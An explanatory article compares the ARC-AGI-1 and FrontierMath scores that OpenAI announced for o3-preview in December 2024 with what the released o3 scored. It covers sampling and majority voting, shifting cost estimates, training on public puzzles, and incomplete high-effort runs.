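# OpenAI's o3: the benchmark scores announced in December 2024 and what the released model scored

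## What OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024

o3 is a reasoning model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT: a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 with two record scores, 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1 and 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The public could not yet use the model. After OpenAI released an o3 on 16 April 2025, independent testers measured 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, at two different settings, and about 10% on FrontierMath.

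The o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and the o3 it released in April 2025 were different models. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that OpenAI confirmed this to them and indicated that the released model did not have the same amount of computation behind it. ARC Prize calls the December model, which OpenAI never released, o3-preview.

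OpenAI announced o3 in the last livestream of its "12 Days of OpenAI" series. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented it with Mark Chen, then senior vice president of research. In Coconote's machine transcript, Chen says every other model scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". OpenAI measured the o3 figure itself. Chen also showed results in contest mathematics, science questions and programming. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, joined them to present o3's scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize had measured these scores itself and published them the same day in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged the event live, noted that OpenAI was opening o3 that day to researchers who wanted to help test its safety.

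### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test in 2019. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) explains that testers give language models the puzzles as text, with each colour written as a digit. Here is an invented example, with 0 for an empty cell.

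```
Example 1      0 3 0        0 0 0
               0 0 0   →    0 0 0
               6 0 0        6 3 0

Example 2      4 0 0        0 0 0
               0 0 8   →    0 0 0
               0 0 0        4 0 8

Test           0 5 0
               0 2 0   →    ?
               0 0 0
```

The rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column. Neither example has two coloured cells in one column, but anyone who knows that solid objects do not pass through each other will put the 2 on the bottom row and the 5 above it.

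The puzzles are designed to require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Each task is unique, so nobody can prepare for it, and ordinary people can solve the tasks without special training. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the test's harder successor, sets out these principles.

Language models did badly on this test for years. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Scores had already risen steeply within 2024 before o3-preview reached 87.5%. A list from Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which Interconnects reproduces, shows OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, at 21% in its preview version and 32% at its high setting, and the more expensive o1 pro at about 50%. OpenAI had announced o1 only three months before o3. Programs built for the puzzles had also improved. ARC Prize mentioned that a large ensemble of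 low-compute entries from the contest site Kaggle could score 81%, though on a different private set of tasks. o3-preview's score was still a clear record, and by a wide margin among language models.

### The problems of FrontierMath

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is an exact integer or another definite object, such as a matrix or a formula, so a script can check it without anyone reading a proof. The problem writers chose large or complicated answers to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents test software in which the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer.

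One of the samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* starts from a sequence whose first terms are 0, 1, 2, 3. A fixed formula gives each later term from the four before it, with multipliers of up to twelve digits. The task is to find the smallest prime *p* that leaves remainder 4 on division by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the *p*-adic integers. (In that number system two whole numbers count as close together when a high power of *p* divides their difference.)

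The published solution reduces the problem to the four roots of a polynomial built from the multipliers. The extension exists if all four roots are equivalent to 1 modulo *p*. The product of the roots then means that *p* divides 370,639,958, and their sum means that it divides 198,130,309,621. The answer is 9811, the only prime factor these two numbers share, which leaves remainder 4 on division by 7 as required.

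The hard part is finding the condition on the roots. A computer can then do the remaining arithmetic in an instant. The script checks only the final number, so a model that finds the right condition but cannot prove it still gets full credit.

Besiroglu and colleagues tested six earlier models, including o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ample thinking time and the ability to run Python. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models at the time scored above 90% on older mathematics benchmarks. Six weeks later, OpenAI claimed that o3 solved 25%.

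### Test-time compute

Chen's phrase "aggressive test time settings" refers to test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, giving it tools, or running it many times on the same problem. All three can raise a score without changing the model.

The released o3 has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested the same model at two of them on ARC-AGI-1, and it scored 41% at low and 53% at medium. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post that o3's performance kept climbing when the company let it think longer.

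A language model can use a tool such as a Python interpreter for work it does slowly or unreliably in prose, like factoring the twelve-digit number above. OpenAI reported that the released o3, using Python, solved 98.4% of the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, in single attempts. In the same post, OpenAI warned against comparing such results with those of models without tools.

Testers can run a model many times on the same problem and combine the attempts, called samples, into one answer. A common method is a majority vote, which selects the most frequent answer. On the AIME, a vote over eight samples raised o3's score from 98.4% to 100%. Interconnects pointed out that the shaded parts of the bars in OpenAI's earlier o1 charts showed results from a vote over 64 samples, which readers commonly missed. For the December puzzle scores, ARC Prize ran o3-preview with 6 samples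 per task and again with 1,024.

The effect of a vote can be large. Suppose that a model gets a certain problem right in 40% of its samples, and that its wrong answers are scattered, so that no two of them ever agree. With five samples, the correct answer wins the vote whenever it appears at least twice. The probability of that is

1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 1 − 0.078 − 0.259 = 0.663.

If exactly one sample is correct, all five answers differ, and a random pick among them is right a fifth of the time. That adds 0.259 ÷ 5 = 0.052. The vote therefore succeeds about 71% of the time, even though each sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

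Now suppose the model makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong. Each sample then has a 60% chance of giving that wrong answer, the correct answer needs at least three of the five votes, and the chance of success falls to 32%. Taking more samples lowers it further.

| Samples | Success if wrong answers are scattered | Success if wrong answers all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
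| 5 | 71% | 32% |
| 11 | 97% | 25% |

A vote finds the model's most common answer and helps only on problems where that answer is correct, so a benchmark average alone is not enough to work out the benefit. A model that scores 40% might be right two times in five on every problem, in which case voting could raise its score a lot. Or it might always solve two-fifths of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case voting over a thousand samples would gain nothing. Voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as grids or integers. Proofs are hard to match because two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no sentences.

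The alternative to voting is to use a checker to select the best sample. With a perfect checker, one correct sample is enough, so the model in the example would succeed 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time with five samples, whether or not its wrong answers match. With an unreliable checker, the figure could be much lower. Researchers write pass@5 for the share of problems on which at least one of five samples is correct, and consensus@5 for the result of a vote. The two are easy to confuse, and Interconnects corrected its article on the day of the announcement for mixing them up.

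### Timeline

- **8 November 2024.** Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath.
- **20 December 2024.** OpenAI announces o3 and its scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath.
- **January 2025.** A dispute breaks out over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems. In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute concedes that it had not been clear enough about the relationship.
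- **16 April 2025.** OpenAI releases o3, together with a smaller model, o4-mini.
- **18 April 2025.** Epoch AI publishes its own FrontierMath result for the released o3, a date given by Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*. The size of the gap made the headline for Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10%”*.
- **22 April 2025.** ARC Prize publishes its retest of the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1.
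- **12 June 2026.** Epoch AI releases a corrected version of FrontierMath, having addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT. It announced on 28 May 2026, in its *Model Release Notes*, that the model would leave on 26 August, and a banner on the launch post now lists it as no longer available in ChatGPT. Developers and outside testers can still run o3 through OpenAI's API, but it is deprecated and scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026. After that, testing the released model again would require dedicated capacity, which some developers may be able to arrange. The December 2024 scores cannot be checked this way, because OpenAI never offered o3-preview through the API.

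## The December ARC-AGI-1 scores

The 87.5% announced on the livestream was one of four scores. ARC Prize tested o3-preview on two sets of tasks, each at two sample counts that OpenAI chose.

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
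| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

The scores on 100 tasks are not whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test grid. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, explains this and how the test divides its tasks. Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks, published 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and kept 200 back. Half of those 200 make up the private set, which only programs running on the contest's servers, without internet access, can attempt. Commercial models have to receive tasks through their company's API, and the organisers did not want to give the private set to companies that might train on it, so they made the semi-private set for these models.

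That arrangement is a compromise, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the following year's contest, acknowledges that tasks sent through commercial APIs carry some risk of leakage. The public evaluation tasks are more exposed, since anyone can download them with their solutions. o3-preview scored higher on them, by 7 points with 6 samples and by 4 with 1,024. Contamination, easier tasks or chance could explain the difference.

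Both scores are uncertain because the test had only 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random draw from all the tasks Chollet might have written, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way on the 75.7% and 6 or 7 points on the 87.5%. Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions and asked for a larger private set. Both scores would still be records at the low end of these ranges, because even o1 pro had reached only about 50%.

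ARC Prize verified both semi-private scores as the best to date, but only the 6-sample run qualified for its public leaderboard. The leaderboard's rules, as quoted by Interconnects, limit spending to $10,000 for the 500 semi-private and public tasks combined, or $20 a task. At the prices ARC Prize used in December 2024, the 6-sample run cost about $8,700. The 1,024-sample run used roughly 172 times as much compute and was far over the limit.

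Neither run could win the contest's $600,000 grand prize, although 87.5% is above the required 85%, because the prize was for a score on the private set. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* that o3-preview also broke the contest's rules because it could not run on the contest's server and needed far more than the permitted time.

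### Tokens and samples

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives the average length of one attempt on the semi-private set:

33,500,000 ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens

5,700,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens

The two figures are practically the same, so the model made more attempts in the expensive run but did not reason for longer in each one. The running times are consistent with this. About 171 times as many samples took less than 11 times as long, so many must have run in parallel.

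Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated that o3 wrote about 137 pages of text in one attempt and about 43 million words in its 1,024 attempts at one puzzle, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (Ord 2025). He added that his ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes.

For the public set, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per attempt with 6 samples but 23,000 with 1,024. ARC Prize does not explain the difference. The larger run's total is equally consistent with 512 attempts per task of the same length as in the smaller run, 1,024 shorter attempts, or a mistake in the table.

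On the semi-private set, increasing the number of samples from 6 to 1,024 raised the score by 11.8 points. That is a little over seven doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by Forethought, describes exponentially growing costs for steady gains as typical of brute force, but says refined methods can show the same pattern. Mitchell at first called the 1,024-sample run "brute-force compute". She withdrew the term in favor of "heuristic search" because the language model guides each attempt instead of trying possibilities blindly.

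Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain how o3 combined 1,024 attempts into an answer. ARC Prize's report gives the sample counts but not the method of combining them. Mitchell understood it to be a majority vote. Interconnects inferred the same from o1 pro, which, according to one industry analysis, picks the most common of several parallel responses. In the forum thread *o3*, one commenter first assumed that the model searched a tree of partial solutions, then passed on rumours of a majority vote, stressing that they were unconfirmed.

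A vote could produce a gain of this kind. Suppose the model finds the correct grid in 10% of its attempts, and no single wrong grid turns up in more than 5%. In six attempts, the correct grid fails to appear at all 53% of the time. In 1,024 attempts it appears about 102 times against at most about 51 for any rival, and it almost always wins. (ARC-AGI-1 normally allows two guesses per task, so a correct grid in second place might count as well.)

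A separate model that picked the best attempt could also have raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone which method OpenAI used.

### The changing cost estimates

OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview, so every published cost is a token count multiplied by another model's price. ARC Prize has used three such prices, but the token counts have not changed. Each semi-private task used 335,000 tokens with 6 samples and 57 million with 1,024.

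| Date of estimate | Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | about $60 | $20 | withheld; about $3,400 by multiplication |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $600 | $200 | about $34,400 by multiplication |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

In December 2024, ARC Prize listed a cost of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the public set. It gave no cost for the larger run because OpenAI had not settled its pricing, but it did say that run used roughly 172 times as much compute. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million. The larger run's token count suggests about half as much, $570,000, because its attempts were shorter, for reasons that remain unexplained.

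In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute it used, but that it was "still a proxy". TechCrunch put the new estimate for the 1,024-sample run at about $30,000 a task. Beger and colleagues later gave $20,000, while multiplying $200 by 172 gives $34,400, so the estimates varied widely even within one pricing scheme.

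The March estimate may also count repeated sampling twice, because it multiplies ARC Prize's token counts by o1-pro's price per token. The token counts include every sample. If o1-pro runs several responses in parallel and charges for them through a higher price per token, that price already includes repeated sampling too.

In December 2025 ARC Prize began estimating the cost from the price of o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released model. This brought the estimate for the 6-sample run back near the first one, to $26 a task.

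One row of its results table appears to use the old price. It lists the 6-sample run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 a task. The run used 111 million tokens, so this is about $600 per million, the o1-pro price. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 a task. The other three rows all match the $80 price. In the table, a public task therefore appears to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens.

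The revisions also put the 6-sample run above the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. Running all 500 tasks would cost $11,560 at $80 per million tokens and almost $87,000 at the o1-pro price. The run qualified at the price in use at the time, and ARC Prize still describes it as eligible.

Ord's conclusions about o3 depended on these estimates. In his January 2025 essay, he thought that o3 probably got more out of each dollar than o1, though he found it hard to be sure. In April, after the o3 points were moved to ten times the cost, he wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend" and that he was less impressed than before. The return to roughly the original cost removes most of the reason for his April judgement.

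Ord's other objection, which holds whatever the price of o3, is that ARC Prize's chart never compared o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the compute of o1 at its low setting, and the more expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. Readers who saw 32% for o1 and 87.5% for o3 were therefore comparing different models using different amounts of compute. A fair comparison would have needed o1 with many samples, or o3-preview with fewer.

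By any of the estimates, o3-preview was an expensive way to solve these puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

### Training on the public tasks

The December 2024 charts labelled o3 "tuned". ARC Prize explained that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 easier tasks) and had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much of the score the training accounted for.

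Later accounts are less exact than the December wording. In April 2025 ARC Prize referred to 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and Ord referred to the public test set. Either phrase could suggest that OpenAI had trained on the evaluation tasks. Mitchell's figure, 300 of the 400 training tasks, agrees with the December wording.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of the AI industry, made the fullest case against how OpenAI presented the scores. He accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules, but objected that a listener to the livestream could easily have thought the model "took the test cold", with a few sample items, as a person would. It had trained on hundreds of examples, far more than people need. Marcus thought Altman made this worse by saying on the livestream that OpenAI had not targeted the test.

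Marcus also objected to the charts, which left out competing work. A system from an MIT laboratory had scored about halfway between o1 and o3, and leaving it out made the jump look larger than it was. He quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, on the training. Wolf acknowledged that training on a training set is normal, but he had hoped that a model close to human-level ability would no longer need to train for each task.

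Mitchell's objection concerned the purpose of the test. ARC-AGI-1 had appealed to her because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on the puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and preferably little computation. The winning programs in the 2024 contest had already disappointed her in all three respects. She still found o3's performance "quite amazing", and wondered in a footnote whether it could do as well without training on the puzzles.

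Training o3-preview on 300 tasks from the training set can be defended because the set exists for developers to train on, as Chollet said at the time. Mitchell says the organisers encouraged researchers to use it to learn what kinds of concept come up. Every task is unique, so memorising answers to the training tasks doesn't help in the evaluation. The leading contest programs had trained on the same material, often after generating many variations of it, so the 300 tasks gave o3-preview no special advantage over them.

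The comparison with OpenAI's earlier models is harder to defend. According to Ord's essay, OpenAI had not tuned the o1 systems for the puzzles, so an unknown part of the gain from o1 to o3 came from the tuning. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argues that such comparisons need at least a caveat. One reply was that progress in machine learning usually comes from different data and an adjusted algorithm, so it makes little sense to add a caveat only to o3's results.

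That reply works if the question is which system solves more puzzles, but not if it is how much better o3 had become at problems unlike those in its training, which was the claim that made the result famous. It is fairly clear that 300 examples could teach a model how the grids look as rows of digits, what form the answer takes, and which kinds of transformation Chollet liked to use. Measuring how many points this adds would take an experiment.

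Marcus, Chollet and the data scientist Adan Becerra agreed that the obvious experiment was to test a version of o3 that had not been trained on ARC puzzles. At the December 2024 price, running the semi-private set with 6 samples per puzzle would have cost about $2,000. But OpenAI may not have had such a version to test. An OpenAI employee said publicly that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's general training data and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning for them on the final version. If so, OpenAI would have had to repeat part of the training without the puzzles to create one.

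The effect of training on the 300 tasks has not been measured, and testing the released o3 cannot replace that experiment. OpenAI did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI, but it could also have scored lower because it is a different model or used less compute.

### Chollet's interpretation

Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report on the result that o3 was "a genuine breakthrough" and could adapt to tasks it had never encountered before. His assessment mattered because he had long argued that language models could not do this.

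In Chollet's explanation, a language model is a store of small programs learned from human writing, and a prompt retrieves one and runs it. This works well on familiar problems but fails on new ones, which in his view is why GPT-4o scored only 5%. To solve a new puzzle, the solver has to combine familiar pieces into a program it has never used. In the falling-cells puzzle shown earlier, for instance, it has to combine "things fall" with "solid things do not pass through each other". He thought that o3 had this ability and that earlier language models lacked it. He did not believe that giving GPT-4 more compute could have produced the same result.

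Chollet first presented his explanation of how o3 achieved its scores as speculation. He suggested that the model searches through many possible chains of thought, each describing in words how to solve the puzzle, while a second model judges which look promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that explores a branching tree of moves and concentrates on the best branches. By the end of the report, he stated as fact that o3 works by this kind of search.

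Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, disagreed. Because o3 came so soon after o1, he thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had used the same method on a larger scale, with one language model, trained by reinforcement learning, writing out its reasoning from start to finish. OpenAI employees described o3 in similar terms.

The token counts support Lambert on one point. Chollet cited the tens of millions of tokens per task as a sign of a vast search. Lambert first estimated from the costs that o3 used about 80 million tokens per answer, more than any model of the time could write in one go, and he saw why that number would suggest a search. But the tokens Chollet cited were divided among 1,024 attempts at each task, or about 56,000 per attempt, which is a plausible length for a single chain of reasoning. The high token count therefore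 does not show that o3 used a tree search. It does not rule one out within each attempt either, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle the matter.

Chollet also saw limitations in o3. A plan written in words cannot be run like a computer program to see whether it works, so another model has to judge it, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. He believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning written by people, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself. He did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The model still failed some very easy tasks, and he expected it to struggle with the harder ARC-AGI-2.

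Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find straightforward. Mikel Bober-Irizar, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, suspected that grid size was the cause. A model that reads a grid as a long string of digits must track cells that are far apart in the text, which is harder in a larger grid even if the rule is the same. He took tasks that a smaller OpenAI model, o1-mini, could solve and doubled every row and column. In the example he shows, o1-mini consistently failed the enlarged version. If o3-preview had the same weakness, some of its misses are weak evidence about its ability to find rules.

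Chollet described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles, though that depends on which people it is compared with. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% for people on the public evaluation set, well below o3-preview's 91.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

A correct grid also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The day after the announcement, Mitchell asked whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles or had found patterns that happened to give the right answer. To investigate this, she, Beger and colleagues later tested the released o3 on 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside" and "above", and asked it to state the rule as well as draw the grid. With text input, medium reasoning effort and Python, it got 75.6% of the grids right, compared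 with 73% for people.

o3 did less well at stating the rules behind its answers. About 28% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea. In one puzzle, the solver had to extract a shape from a patterned background. o3 instead looked for the one colour absent from the first row and first column and cropped the grid around it. This rule fitted all the examples but did not involve shapes.

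The corresponding figure for people was 8%, but the researchers could not classify about another 20% of the human rules, mostly because there was no clear answer. The gap would disappear if all of those rules had also missed the idea, but that is an extreme assumption, and the study suggests that o3 relied on shortcuts more often than people did. However, it tested the released model on easier puzzles, so its results don't show how often o3-preview took shortcuts in December 2024.

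## The released o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

On 22 April 2025, six days after OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. It had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, on 740 tasks in all. Most high-effort attempts returned no answer. The low and medium settings produced these scores on the semi-private sets, which have 100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and 120 for ARC-AGI-2.

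| Result | o3, low effort | o3, medium effort | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 score | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | $1.22 | $2.52 | $0.05 | $0.23 |

At medium effort, o3 was the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested, but it scored 23 points below what o3-preview achieved with 6 samples per task and 34 points below the 87.5% from the livestream. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. If the models had been tested on two separate draws of 100 tasks, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 13 points. They were tested on the same tasks, which should make the comparison more precise.

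The 53% may be slightly too low. At medium effort o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If o3 had solved those seven at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored 57%. Solving all seven would have brought it to 60%, still well short of o3-preview's score.

ARC Prize's labels "low" and "high" refer to sample counts for o3-preview (6 and 1,024) but to reasoning effort for the released o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* puts o3-preview's 76% (low) beside the released model's 41% (low), as if "low" meant the same thing for both. o3-preview also had an effort setting, but ARC Prize's December results list only the sample count.

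The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, while the model tested in December 2024 scored 75.7% in the run that met the leaderboard's compute budget. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) treats the two models as one and presents 53% as OpenAI's score once the compute budget was normalised.

### The unfinished high-effort run

At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Because the 82% leaves out the unanswered tasks, it isn't comparable to the lower score from o3-preview's 6-sample run. ARC Prize published the figure for transparency but kept it off the leaderboard and warned readers not to report it.

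The warning was justified. With an 82% success rate on 37 tasks, o3 solved about 30, so its true score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30%, if it would have failed the 63 missing tasks, to about 93%, if it would have solved them all. Without knowing anything about the missing tasks, nobody could say whether o3 did worse at high effort than at low effort, or better than o3-preview.

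Answers that came back early were correct more often than later ones, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Models running with less compute had also been less likely to solve the tasks that never returned an answer. The model reasons for longer on hard puzzles, so the connection has more time to fail before the answer arrives. The time limit therefore removed mostly hard puzzles, which is why ARC Prize called the partial results an upper bound at best.

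The usual rule is to mark every missing task wrong, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. At medium effort, this lowered o3's score by at most seven points. At high effort, it would have given o3 a misleadingly low score of about 30%, less than the same model scored at low effort.

ARC Prize later listed scores for both models at high effort, so it is possible to see how misleading the partial results were.

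| Model and test | Tasks answered | Correct among those answered | Possible range for the full set | Score listed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% to 93% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% to 97% | 58.7% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 1% to 88% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 2% to 92% | 6.1% |

If o3 did equally well in the later run on the 37 tasks that had returned a result the first time, it solved about 30 of the other 63, or 48%, compared with 82% of those 37. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 46%, compared with 89%. o4-mini scored seven points higher than o3 on the partial results and two points lower on the later ones, although a two-point difference on 100 tasks means very little.

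o3's partial figure on ARC-AGI-2 is close to its later score, but this is probably luck, since 6% of 15 tasks is about one task. o4-mini's partial figure of 18% came from two tasks and was three times its later score.

Selection also limits what ARC Prize could learn about the value of extra reasoning. It compared medium and high effort on the same tasks and found that o3 consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answers. But its chart highlights tasks that o3 solved at both settings, where high effort could not have improved accuracy. Any improvement would have to come from tasks that o3 got wrong at medium effort, and many of those were probably among the 63 for which it returned no answer at high effort. The comparison therefore gives little support to The Decoder's interpretation that more computation does not necessarily improve performance.

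Timeouts were still a problem for testers in 2026, when ARC Prize could not complete the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists "N/A" for that setting.

### The later scores of 60.8% and 59.3%

ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives the complete high-effort scores. o3 scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.50 a task. o3-pro, the more expensive version of the released model, scored 59.3% at $4.16 a task.

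ARC Prize does not say when it ran these tests. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* includes a table of the top-performing models as of 14 May 2025. The table lists o3 at medium effort but not at high effort, although the high-effort scores of 60.8% and 6.5% would have ranked first on both tests. ARC Prize therefore probably completed the high-effort run after that date.

ARC Prize dates the post to 5 June 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3-pro, going by the release date in Epoch AI's *o3-pro*. The text calls o3-pro "upcoming", but the table beneath it already includes the model's score. ARC Prize may have had early access or added the row after the release.

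The costs suggest that ARC Prize updated the table. In April, o3 at medium effort cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 task. In the later table, high effort costs $0.83 per task, about a third as much, even though it uses more tokens. The price per token had probably fallen by the time ARC Prize calculated the second figure.

ARC Prize is less clear about how it got the run to finish. Its test software used synchronous requests, which keep the connection open until the model finishes its answer, and these repeatedly timed out when models reasoned for a long time. ARC Prize mentions that OpenAI had begun to offer a "background mode" to deal with such failures, but does not say whether it used this mode for o3 or how many of the 100 tasks it received answers for. If some answers were still missing and ARC Prize followed its usual rule, 60.8% is a slight underestimate.

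On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored about 8 points higher at high effort than at medium effort. Part of that difference may come from the seven tasks that o3 did not answer at medium effort and that ARC Prize marked wrong, so the gain from longer reasoning could be anywhere from 1 to 8 points. o3-pro cost about eight times as much as o3 and did no better. The best ARC-AGI-1 score in the table for either released model is about 15 points below the score of o3-preview's cheaper run.

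### Five differences between o3-preview and the released o3

ARC Prize lists five differences between the o3 announced in December 2024 and the released o3, based partly on what OpenAI told it: the underlying model, image input, the compute available, training on ARC puzzles, and tuning for products. These differences overlap, since image input, puzzle training and product tuning could each make the released o3 a different model. Only the compute concerns how OpenAI ran the model after training it.

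A different model could explain the whole gap, but OpenAI has said little in public about how the two differ. The Decoder reports that the released o3 is smaller and has a different architecture, but ARC Prize's own post includes neither detail. In a message quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize wrote that "All released o3 compute tiers are smaller than the version we [benchmarked]". That statement is about compute, and it may be the source of the claim that the model is smaller. A smaller model would fit the lower scores, but there is little evidence for one.

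Image input is the least likely of the five to matter directly. o3-preview could only read text, while the released o3 also accepts images. But ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as rows of digits, so o3 did not need image input to solve them. It could still have mattered indirectly if training the model on images as well had weakened its reasoning about text.

Beger and colleagues gave the released o3 their simpler puzzles as text and as pictures. At medium effort and without Python, it produced 77.1% of the grids correctly from text and 5.6% from pictures. With Python, which let it use image-processing software, its score on pictures rose to 29.2%. It often misjudged the size of the grid. In 27% of the tasks, it stated the intended rule for the pictures but produced the wrong grid.

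Beger and colleagues say that earlier evaluations of o3 used text, so these results matter less than they would if ARC Prize had given o3 text in December and images in April. The results also don't show whether training on images made o3 worse, because there is no text-only version of the released model to compare it with. When given text, o3 did at least slightly better than the people in the study, who saw the puzzles as images.

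The released o3 had less compute available, which almost certainly explains part of the gap. For o3-preview, OpenAI told ARC Prize to set the reasoning effort and also the number of samples, which ARC Prize describes as a second way to increase test-time compute.

Both models did better with more compute. o3-preview's score rose by almost 12 points when it went from 6 samples to 1,024, and the released o3 went from 41% at low effort to 60.8% at high. It is less clear whether extra samples could raise the released model's score to 75.7%. Beger and colleagues describe the two guesses that ARC Prize allows per task as two independent runs. If ARC Prize tested the released o3 this way, the model had two attempts at each task, while o3-preview had at least six.

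Each doubling of the number of samples added about 1.6 points for o3-preview. At that rate, going from two attempts to six would add only 2 or 3 points of the 15-point gap. The rate may not hold here, however, because it comes from a different model and from large numbers of samples, and the first few samples often add more than later ones.

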